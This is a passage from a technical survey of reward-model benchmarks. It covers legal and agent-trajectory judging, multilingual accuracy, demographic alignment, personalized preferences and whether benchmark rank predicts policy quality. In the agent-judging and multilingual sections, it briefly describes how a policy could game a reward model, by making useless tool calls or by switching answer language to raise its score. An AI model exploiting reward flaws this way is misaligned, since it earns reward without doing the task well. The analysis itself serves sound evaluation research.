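The pattern is similar in specialist fields. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), general language models acting as judges beat most dedicated reward models, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring nearly 87. Scalar reward models had been among the leaders on several older benchmarks. According to the paper, most reward models did worse on legal tasks because good legal preference data is scarce and general preferences hardly transfer to law. The best judges are also newer than many reward models and probably much larger, so some of the gap may come from general ability. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialized in law, had no clear advantage, which suggests that legal knowledge alone doesn't make a good judge.

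*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a reward model trained from Qwen3-14B on pairs in which the same scientist had rated both items for novelty, feasibility and probability. On unseen pairs, the biology version agreed with scientists 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. Existing automated evaluators did worse.

To judge whether these figures are high, the researchers measured how often one conference reviewer shared another's preference between two submissions. Their reward models exceeded that rate, but the existing evaluators didn't. The comparison is rough because the reviewers and the reward models performed different tasks. A model could also score above the rate at which two people agree, as the arithmetic of noisy labels showed.

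### Judging agents

Plan-RewardBench has 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. About 70% of the trajectories come from ordinary runs, and the rest contain planted mistakes. Three language models scored each trajectory, and a separate check removed pairs whose ranking was doubtful. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged only 69.96%, compared with 50% for guessing.

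QRM-Gemma-2-27B and INF-ORM were 0.2 points apart on RewardBench 2 but 16.4 apart on Plan-RewardBench. The low scores on Plan-RewardBench may only reflect a difficult task, but difficulty less easily explains the wider gap between the two models. Trajectory length can't fully explain it, because QRM scored 55.6% and INF-ORM 79.9% on easy single-turn planning tasks, which averaged only about 1,200 tokens.

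Some of the errors come from rules of thumb that work well enough in chat. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly, as if more activity meant more help. They also gave credit for retrying a failed call, even when the agent repeated exactly the same call. A policy trained on these verdicts could earn reward by making useless calls.

Scalar reward models did best when the trajectory contained explicit signs of success or failure. The Qwen version of Skywork V2 scored 75.4% on recovering from errors, slightly more than the best chat model. The scalar models scored between 49% and 59% on safety refusals, while GPT-5 reached 84.8%. With only 51 refusal pairs, each scalar score has a margin of error of about 14 points, but GPT-5's lead is too large to be chance. The INF-ORM model scored 58.5% on these refusals, after getting 96.4% on RewardBench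 2's Safety domain. A reward model's ability to recognize a good refusal in a single answer evidently doesn't carry over to refusals that follow a long series of harmless steps.

### Twenty-three other languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested reward models outside English in *M-RewardBench* by translating 2,869 RewardBench items into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed items that were badly translated or depended on English. Because every language has the same items, differences in accuracy between languages are easier to interpret than if each had its own test.

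All the models did worse in other languages than in English. Generative judges lost about 3 points on average, while scalar models and DPO-trained models used as implicit reward models lost more than 8. The ranking changed less than the scores, with a correlation of 0.92 between English and multilingual results, so English accuracy was a fairly good guide to which model would do best in other languages but not to how accurate it would be.

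A translated item can be harder because the translation damaged the answers or because the model is worse at judging them in that language. Gureja and colleagues tested the first explanation by translating the items again with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker system than Google's. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher with Google's translations, so translation quality has some effect, and a perfect translation might raise scores further.

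But poor translation can't explain the largest losses. On the Chat section, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 20.8 points lower than in English, while GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.6 points lower on the same translated text, so the translations must have kept enough of the content for a capable judge to choose correctly. URM's overall accuracy also ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.4% and 84.7% in those languages. In terms of measurement invariance, it looks like the model itself fails in some languages, beyond any effect of harder items.

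Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also judged a sample of items. They agreed with the labels 80% to 87% of the time at first, and 94% to 98% after the researchers refined the data. Most disagreements were on safety items where the speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these as annotation errors and discussed them with the speakers. The later figures therefore overstate how well translation preserved the original preferences, because some of the improvement came from speakers adopting the benchmark's standard.

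M-RewardBench separately tests how well models judge translations, which is a different skill from judging answers in another language. The test has 800 pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese, scored by human translators. URM averaged 79.8%, close to the 82.5% of GPT-4o, the best model. URM may have done well partly because German and Chinese are well represented in training data. On the harder pairs, where the translators gave the two translations closer scores, GPT-4o got only 61% of the English-to-German pairs right.

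*CroCo* (2026) found that the Qwen version of Skywork V2 and a newer general model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, both beat the original M-RewardBench results from 2024. Absolute accuracy has improved, but the gap with English could remain. Because the items are translations of RewardBench, a reward model that had learned the English items might also score better on some of the translated ones.

Newly written items would avoid this. MM-Eval, which *mR3* (2025) uses alongside M-RewardBench, covers 18 languages in its main sections and 122 in another. But its items aren't the same across languages, so a lower score in one language may just mean the questions were harder.

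Accuracy can also be unaffected by a difference in scoring between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) finds that evaluators give the same content higher scores in languages with less training data. If a judge adds two points to every Swahili answer, its ranking of those answers doesn't change. For a scalar reward model, such a shift may be harmless when the prompt is also in Swahili, because training doesn't determine how scores on different prompts compare. It would matter if a policy could answer the same prompt in either language, since it could then increase its reward by switching. The paper describes M-RewardBench as professionally translated by people, but Gureja and colleagues used machine translation with human checks, so translation errors may have contributed to some of the shifts.

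## Whether scores hold for different groups of people

A benchmark's accuracy figure pools the labels of all its annotators. A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asked, so when two groups prefer different answers to the same prompt, it can match only one group's preference. Its overall accuracy can therefore rise while its agreement with the smaller group falls.

Suppose a majority group casts 80% of the votes on every pair of answers, a minority group casts 20%, and members of each group always agree with one another. The two groups prefer the same answer in 70% of the pairs and different answers in the other 30%. On the pairs where the groups agree, an older and a newer reward model both pick the preferred answer 80% of the time. On the disputed pairs, the older model picks the majority's answer 50% of the time and the newer one picks it 90% of the time.

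| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the majority | 71% | 83% |
| Accuracy for the minority | 71% | 59% |
| Accuracy over all votes | 71% | 78.2% |
| Average of the two groups' accuracies | 71% | 71% |

The newer model scores 7.2 points higher overall, but it is no better on the pairs where everyone agrees, and its score for the minority fell by 12 points. If the benchmark recorded only the majority's answer for each pair, as many benchmarks do, the reported gain would be 12 points. There is no gain when each group gets equal weight.

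In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) found signs of this masking in real data. They trained a small Llama policy with DPO on PRISM and on Community Alignment, then measured how much more probable it made the answer each person had chosen than the one they had rejected. This margin tended to be smaller for education groups with few participants, but the difference did not show in the average over all comparisons. Each test used only 425 comparisons, so the results for the smallest groups rest on few judgments. Education also may not be the cause, since Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar weakness on Community Alignment and traced it to how the dataset was put together.

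### Whose opinions reward models favor

Opinion surveys offer a more direct way to compare groups, because many people answer the same questions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used OpinionQA, a set of 493 US survey questions with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. Seven reward models scored every answer option as if it were a reply to the question. Yang converted each question's scores into percentages, with higher-scoring options getting larger shares, and compared these with the percentage of each group that chose each option.

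For questions with ordered options, the measure of agreement is

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options. The distance is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one set of percentages into the other, multiplied by the number of steps they would move. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, with alignment across all PRISM respondents ranging from 0.732 to 0.930. But the order of groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between two models' orderings averaged 0.67. It was higher for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and much lower for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05). The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less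 formal education. Groups with more extreme political views ranked low.

A stable ordering could mean that the reward models share opinions, but the alignment measure could also produce one when the models have hardly any opinions. If a model scores all three options of a question equally, each option gets a third. A group that splits 40%, 30% and 30% then has an alignment of 0.95 with the model, while a group that splits 80%, 10% and 10% has only 0.65. Several models that score options almost equally would therefore all rank groups with mixed opinions above groups that mostly agree, which fits the low ranks of the political extremes. Comparing the observed ordering with the one produced by a model that scores all options equally would show how much of the 0.67 comes from the models' opinions.

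The seven models, which include Starling, UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant, are also old and no longer among the leaders. Yang gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. More recent work supports the general idea that reward models carry values that don't come from their preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and on Gemma and traces differences in their values to those base models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same source and amount of preference data.

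Average scores are a poor way to compare how reward models treat different groups. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) had eight reward models score 2,000 expert-written abstracts from each of eight academic fields, treating each field as an occupational group. Every model gave some fields higher average scores than others, which the paper calls unfair. It measures unfairness as the largest gap between fields divided by the model's average score, and by that measure the two models ranked highest on RewardBench were the fairest. But that ratio means little, because reward scores have no natural zero and aren't comparable across prompts. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models' scores match economists' preferences less often than physicists'.

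### How the number of raters can create a gap

Even when groups rate the same texts, one group can seem to agree less with a model just because fewer of its members took part. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) show how large this effect can be in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They tested 23 open language models as judges of how polite, intimate or offensive a text is, on a five-point scale. For each text, they compared the judge's probabilities for the five ratings with each demographic group's ratings, using a similarity score equivalent to Yang's alignment measure.

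In a hypothetical case, two groups hold identical views of a text, and half of each group would rate it 2 and half 3. A perfect judge gives each rating a probability of 50%. If only one person from a group rates the text, half of the judge's probability is one step away from that person's rating, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.875. More raters bring the group's ratings closer to its true split.

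| Raters from the group | Average similarity to a perfect judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.953 |
| Very many | 1.000 |

The judge would seem 0.078 closer to a group with four raters per text than to a group with one, even though the two groups agree completely. In the actual data, many texts had only one Black or one Asian rater. Among the judges, base models, which have learned only to predict text, were 0.089 closer to White raters than to Black raters. The gap was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

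Occhipinti and colleagues then kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeated the comparison 20 times. The gaps shrank substantially for base models, and a few changed direction. They also shrank for instruction-tuned models, but all 12 still matched White raters more closely than Black raters. A second check, which counted only whether a judge's most probable rating was also the group's most common one, gave the same order. The difference by race in instruction-tuned judges therefore seems real, but its original size was partly due to who had rated which texts.

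These judges are general language models rating short texts, so the figures don't apply directly to reward models. But researchers can make the same mistake whenever they compare a reward model with groups that supplied different numbers of labels per item.

### Reward models for individual countries

If a general reward model fits some groups poorly, developers can train another on those groups' preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this with PRISM participants from seven countries. It excluded the United States and the United Kingdom, which it assumed represented majority opinion.

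They compared each country's preferences with the scores of an existing "global" reward model and gave less weight in training to pairs on which the two disagreed. The weight of a pair is

W = min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1)

where r is the global model's score and β sets how sharply the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair keeps its full weight if the global model also prefers the chosen answer. The weight is 0.37 if the global model scores the rejected answer one point higher, and 0.14 if it scores it two points higher. Some versions also dropped most of the pairs on which the country and the global model agreed.

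The table shows accuracy on each country's held-out preferences. The columns for each model use the version that did best on average, which was both steps with tuned settings for the small OpenAssistant model and weighting alone for Ai2's Tulu 3 8B reward model.

| Country | OpenAssistant, before | OpenAssistant, after | Tulu 3, before | Tulu 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
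| South Africa | 64.1 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.7 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 52.7 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 65.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| Average | 58.5 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 63.0 |

The older, weaker model gained 4.9 points on average, but the newer one gained only half a point. Most of the OpenAssistant gain came from ordinary training on the country's preferences, which reached 62.1 without any weighting. Some of that gain may have come from the model learning what PRISM conversations are like rather than learning national preferences. Testing each country's model on the other six countries would help separate these two effects.

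Both general models did worst on Mexico, but that result is uncertain. The published percentages imply that Mexico's test set had 122 pairs, so the models' accuracy there has a margin of error of about nine points. The test set also included only 15% of participants, so a country with 30 participants would have only four or five people in it, and one person with unusual tastes could change the national figure considerably.

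The weighting also rests on Oh and colleagues' reasoning that a preference far from the global model's is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. Such a preference could also reflect where the country differs most from everyone else, and the method would then give less weight to the preferences it is supposed to capture. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that countries contain their own minorities and that PRISM's English conversations may not represent what people in Chile or Israel prefer in their own languages.

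### Tests in which the right answer depends on the asker

Most benchmarks have one right answer per prompt, so they can't show whether a reward model adapts to what different people want. Each of the 1,097 items in *RMGAP* has four answers to the same basic question, and which one is right depends on the prompt. Language models wrote the answers in styles that clearly differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. In one item, a terse, very formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one suits a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop.

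A reward model that ignored these differences and always ranked the four answers in the same order would pick the right answer 25% of the time and get half of the two-answer comparisons right. The best of 24 configurations was Qwen3-235B, a large general model asked to rank all four answers, which picked the right one 49.27% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3 8B version of Skywork V2 scored 49.16% and had the highest score on two-answer comparisons, at 69.97%.

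Each prompt also had two paraphrases. Skywork ranked the four answers in the same order across all three wordings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

These results show that current reward models often miss a preference that the prompt states or strongly implies. They don't show whose preferences the models fit, because no group of people supplied the labels. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked a fifth of the items.

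*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real intent. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs real users' questions with criteria drawn from what each user said they needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the user's criteria and another to avoid meeting them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the criteria, giving the first set an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

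The best judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, got between 72.4% and 75.9% of the pairs right, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models are bad at inferring and applying personal criteria. But in the main test, the judges saw only the question and the answers, with no information about the user. When Gemini received the criteria, it got 97.8% to 99.1% right, so much of the shortfall reflects missing information. Personalization also can't explain why the judges scored above 50% without that information. One possible explanation is that the rejected answers were slightly worse in general. On society and culture questions, for example, annotators rated the rejected answers 4.30 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.97.

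General reward models became less accurate when given the user's past questions. Their accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its earlier level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely criteria. More information about a person evidently helps only if the reward model can infer how it applies to the current question.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of a policy's answers. They ranked six scalar reward models by accuracy, then by how well a small policy's answers met users' criteria after best-of-16 selection or PPO training with each model.

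| Reward model | Average accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank with best-of-16 | Rank with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 66.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 66.8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The paper emphasizes NDCG, a measure of agreement between rankings that gives far more weight to the top of the list. NDCG was 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, while Spearman's rank correlation, which treats all positions alike, was only 0.26 and 0.37. NDCG is higher because InternLM2 7B comes first in every ranking. With six models and the paper's formula, any ranking that puts the right model first has an NDCG of at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order.

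Without InternLM2 7B, the rank correlations are −0.3 and −0.1, mainly because InternLM2 1.8B barely beat guessing on the benchmark but produced the second-best policy. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy figure rests on hundreds of pairs, but that doesn't make up for having only six models, since a rank correlation across six has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The benchmark did better than two earlier personalized test sets, whose rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, but the evidence is too weak to show that it predicts policy quality.

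### Different values or different readings

Two groups may choose different answers because they want different things or because they read the question differently. The first case calls for separate reward models, and the second for better wording. To find out which it is, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, testing single items for differential item functioning, and checking whether ratings of related items fit together in the same way in each group.

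A simple version of the test would change the question raters are asked. Suppose someone writes that they have lost their job. Answer A lists the benefits they can claim, and answer B offers sympathy. In one group, 70% of raters call A "more helpful", compared with 40% in another. The researchers then ask new raters from both groups which answer they would rather receive if they had lost their job. If about 55% of each group choose A, the original gap came from the word "helpful". If the split is still 70% to 40%, the groups probably want different things. As a check, the researchers could also ask which answer has more practical information. Both groups should choose A if they have read the answers in the same way.

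A full invariance test does this systematically. It usually assumes that

rating = intercept + loading × quality + noise

for each kind of rating. The loading is how much a rating rises when quality rises, and the intercept is the group's starting level. Researchers require more and more of the equation to be the same in every group and check at each step whether the fit gets significantly worse. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) applies this test to hate-speech annotation, comparing raters older and younger than 33.

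| What must be equal in both groups | p-value for the loss of fit |
|---|---|
| Loadings | 0.36 |
| Loadings and intercepts | 0.82 |
| Loadings, intercepts and amount of noise | 0.00003 |

The paper concludes that the age groups don't show measurement invariance, because the last step fails, but this is a strict standard. According to *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), comparing group averages requires equal loadings and intercepts. The hate-speech ratings passed both of those steps. The two age groups seem to have used the scale in the same way but with different amounts of noise.

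No one appears to have run a full invariance test on the human raters behind a reward-model benchmark, but researchers have used related methods to compare other groups. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses item response theory to compare a panel of people with a panel of language models. It finds that the two panels can agree about quality but differ on which cases are hard to judge. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for differential item functioning (DIF) between families of language models.

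The main obstacle is a lack of suitable data. The test requires data in which many people from each group judge the same answers, both overall and on several narrower qualities, and each rater's group is recorded. PPE has one vote per comparison. PRISM records participants' backgrounds, but each participant held their own conversations, so few people judged the same pair of answers.

Collecting enough judgments to compare groups is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 70% to 50% between two groups on a single pair, researchers would need about 90 raters per group. For 100 pairs, that is 18,000 judgments, not many more than the 16,038 votes in PPE. But the judgments would have to be concentrated on far fewer pairs than in PPE, and separate questions about accuracy, tone or practical use would multiply the total. Smaller differences require many more raters, about 385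 per group for each pair to detect 60% against 50%.

### Modeling the differences or leaving them out

One way to handle group differences is to build them into the reward model. *PEBS* (2026) starts with a single model trained on the pooled choices of PRISM participants, then calibrates its scores for each rater. Before calibration, the model correctly predicts 64.0% of choices by people outside its training data. Calibration requires earlier judgments from the person. Without them, developers might describe the person's background in the prompt, but that can make the results worse.

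Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling instruction-tuned judges to answer as a Black rater made their ratings less like those of actual Black raters. Black raters' average offensiveness rating was 0.052 above the overall mean on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's average was 0.003 above the mean, and the instruction to answer as a woman raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Yang also added demographic descriptions to prompts for reward models, and most models matched the groups better without them.

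Other methods don't need to know who is asking. Reward models that predict a spread of scores can at least show that people are likely to disagree. The method in *MixDPO* assumes that the strength of people's preferences varies, and learns how much. On PRISM, it raised the average margin across subgroups without lowering the overall one. However, strength in this model is always positive, so it can represent people who prefer A strongly or slightly, but not a minority that prefers B, like the one in the opening example.

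The other reply is to limit a benchmark to matters on which people agree, such as whether a proof is correct or a program runs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate goal from representing different perspectives. A language model passes its test if replacing one person's label in panels of human annotators with the model's lowers agreement within the panel by no more than a small margin. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four language models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

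That doesn't prove the other three matched any group's judgments poorly, because a model can also fail when the data are too noisy to show that it is good enough. If the results were independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only about a quarter of the time. Still, the pooled result can't replace the separate ones.

Limiting the benchmark to pairs on which the groups agree would work well in the opening example. Both reward models score 80% on those pairs, which correctly shows that the newer one is no better at judging them. But the score would no longer cover requests on which people differ, such as those behind the roughly 39% of MultiPref pairs that divided annotators.

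Whether the builders can find the pairs on which people agree also depends on whom they ask. If they draw three voters at random from the example's population, all three come from the same group 52% of the time, so about half of the disputed pairs would look unanimous. Asking two voters, one from each group, would reveal the disagreement on every disputed pair.

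## How well benchmark rank predicts the resulting policy

Premise 4 is that a reward model's rank on fixed test items predicts the quality of the policy obtained with it. Each reward model adds only one data point to a test of this premise, and that data point may require a full training run. Experiments that involve training have therefore typically covered fewer than 20 reward models. Best-of-N requires no training, so one experiment could include more than 100.

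### A reward model in place of the human judge

To avoid the cost of human judges, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) treated a reward model as the true standard of quality in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model took a turn as the standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings.

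For each pairing, the researchers measured how often the substitute agreed with the standard on RewardBench items. They then optimized one policy with the substitute and another with the standard, and compared the two by a "normalised drop ratio":

ratio = (substitute's policy − starting policy) / (standard's policy − starting policy)

Each term is the standard's average score for that policy's answers. If the starting policy scores 1.0, the standard's policy 3.0 and the substitute's policy 2.5, the ratio is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, which means the substitute's policy improved three quarters as much as the standard's.

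The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also recorded where the most accurate substitute's policy ranked among the nine, scoring first place as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. The score averaged 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a substitute picked at random. Choosing by accuracy was clearly better than choosing at random, but it often missed the best reward model.

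These correlations may be higher than they would be for real reward models. The ten models differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong, while real ones also differ in base model, data and biases. The PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which left more room for over-optimization than most developers would allow.

Accuracy was also a weaker predictor when the test prompts differed from those used to compare the policies. The table compares accuracy on the same section of RewardBench with accuracy on whichever other section predicted best.

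| Prompts used to compare policies | Best-of-N, same section | Best-of-N, best other section | PPO, same section | PPO, best other section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

For best-of-N, maths accuracy predicts maths results much better than accuracy on any other section does, but for PPO it hardly predicts them. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO, because every update changes the same policy. When they had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts, the PPO correlation fell steadily, while the best-of-N correlation changed less.

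Adding answers to each test prompt raised the correlation slightly. With two answers per prompt, it was about 0.64 for both methods. With five, it was 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.67 for PPO. Other ways of comparing the two rankings of the five answers raised these figures to as much as 0.68 and 0.69, respectively. For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two, and for a fixed number of comparisons, the extra answers gave no significant advantage under PPO.

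The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. Pairs that set a middling answer against a poor one were the best predictors of best-of-N results, and pairs that set a very good answer against a middling one were the best predictors of PPO results. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further, until most of its answers are good and the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. A benchmark whose wrong answers contain obvious errors would then be better suited to predicting best-of-N results than PPO results.

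### Votes on nine trained policies

Frick and colleagues had real users judge the finished policies. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. The starting model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the answer the reward model scored highest as the chosen answer and the answer at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. The drawn rank was the same for all nine reward models.

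The nine policies then ran on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models, and users cast 12,190 votes. The table compares the policies' Arena scores with the reward models' accuracy on the correctness half of PPE.

| Reward model | Policy's Arena score | Correctness accuracy, average | Correctness accuracy, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
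| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69 | 79 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62 | 71 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60 | 73 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64 | 68 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61 | 71 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61 | 70 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56 | 63 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63 | 70 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61 | 65 |

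Four of the nine reward models produced policies that users liked no better than the starting model. Larger reward models did not always produce better policies. The largest produced the lowest-scoring policy, and InternLM2-20B did worse than the 7B version.

The differences between policies are small. The top policy leads the bottom one by 44 points on the Arena's scale, which means it would win about 56% of votes between the two. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the votes distinguish the top few policies from the bottom few, but the order within each group is uncertain. The seven points between the two Athene policies correspond to a 51% win rate, and confirming a lead that small would take nearly 20,000 votes on that pair alone.

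Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of Arena scores, with an overall correlation of 0.77 given in the paper. Correctness predicted them less well. The correlations calculated from the table are 0.60 for average correctness and 0.75 for maths. Without Athene-RM-70B they fall to 0.33 and 0.61, so a single reward model accounts for much of the relationship.

Each reward model's combined choices produced a ranking of PPE's 20 chatbots. How closely that ranking matched the voters' had almost no correlation with the Arena scores of the policies trained with the reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the voters' ranking almost perfectly, yet its policy scored slightly below the starting model. A reward model can evidently rank chatbots well without being able to pick the better of two answers from the same chatbot, which is what the training required.

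The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker domains instead of its average. By this measure, a reward model that scores 65% on every kind of prompt ranks above one that scores 75% on most and 50% on coding. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. That is plausible for PPO, but in this experiment the starting model had written all the answers in advance, so the policies could not search for weaknesses. A weak domain could affect them only through pairs of answers that the reward model had ordered badly.

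With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.29 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.80 and 0.22 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.77, so the advantage of worst-domain scores could easily be luck. The study also compared dozens of combinations of metric and domain, and the highest of many correlations from nine data points will usually overstate the true correlation.

Among the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. This is weak evidence against RewardBench as a whole, because they had picked models that already scored high on it. Even if the true correlation among such models were 0.3, a sample of nine would give a negative correlation more than a fifth of the time. Contamination may also have contributed to the negative result. The two Skywork models both produced policies that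 performed slightly worse than the starting model, and they came from a team whose first public dataset overlapped with RewardBench.

### Selecting answers with best-of-N

RMB (Zhou et al.) tested whether a reward model's benchmark rank predicts its results in best-of-5 selection. Scalar reward models picked the best of five answers, which came from either one policy or five different ones. The study scored the picks on two helpfulness tests, MixEval-Hard and Arena-Hard, and one safety test, AdvBench. Across these tests and policies, RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results, while RewardBench's correlated poorly.

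The format in which the right answer must beat several wrong ones generally predicted policy performance better than simple pairs did. Giving more weight to pairs that two large language models voted on consistently made no difference. RMB's leaderboard has only eight scalar reward models, so a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. GPT-4 supplied RMB's labels and a language model judges Arena-Hard, so some of the agreement may reflect preferences that language models share.

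Malik and colleagues ran the largest experiment, for RewardBench 2. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it rated highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average test score of the answers they selected, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.91.

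The domain scores mostly predicted what they should. Factuality scores correlated most strongly with the overall result, and Math scores predicted maths and coding results well. Focus and Ties scores predicted less, as expected, since none of the seven tests measures what they cover.

The 0.87 correlation was measured under favorable conditions, though. The reward models ranged from very poor to very good, which makes any correlation higher. The researchers also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. When they tried stronger policies, more of the 16 answers were already correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less, and results on one test no longer predicted results on another. The correlation is likely to be lower for a policy that usually answers correctly. It can also be lower on specialized tasks, as in the counseling experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

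### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 of their own reward models, and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. A version that Ai2 had trained with DPO on some of the same preference data scored 60.3.

The three reward models trained on reversed preferences produced policies that scored 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4. Policy scores leveled off among better reward models. Nine reward models from the policy's own family had RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

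The table shows how much the correlation depends on which reward models it includes. The figures are calculated from the published scores. "On-policy" again means the reward model came from the policy's family and had trained on similar prompts.

| Reward models included | Number | RewardBench 2 with best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| On-policy | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
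| On-policy, without the three trained on reversed preferences | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| All, without the three trained on reversed preferences | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |

A developer would probably choose a reward model for this policy from the nine strong on-policy models. Among these nine, the correlation is −0.26, with a 95% interval from about −0.79 to 0.49, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Removing the lowest-scoring model changes it only to −0.22.

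Some of the fall from 0.88 would happen even if the benchmark predicted equally well at every level. Dropping the worst models leaves less variation to predict, which statisticians call restriction of range. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the narrower group should be

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full one. For RewardBench 2 scores, narrowing the group from 12 on-policy models to nine gives a u of about 0.31. The formula then predicts that the correlation will fall from 0.93 to 0.61 for best-of-16 and from 0.88 to 0.50 for PPO.

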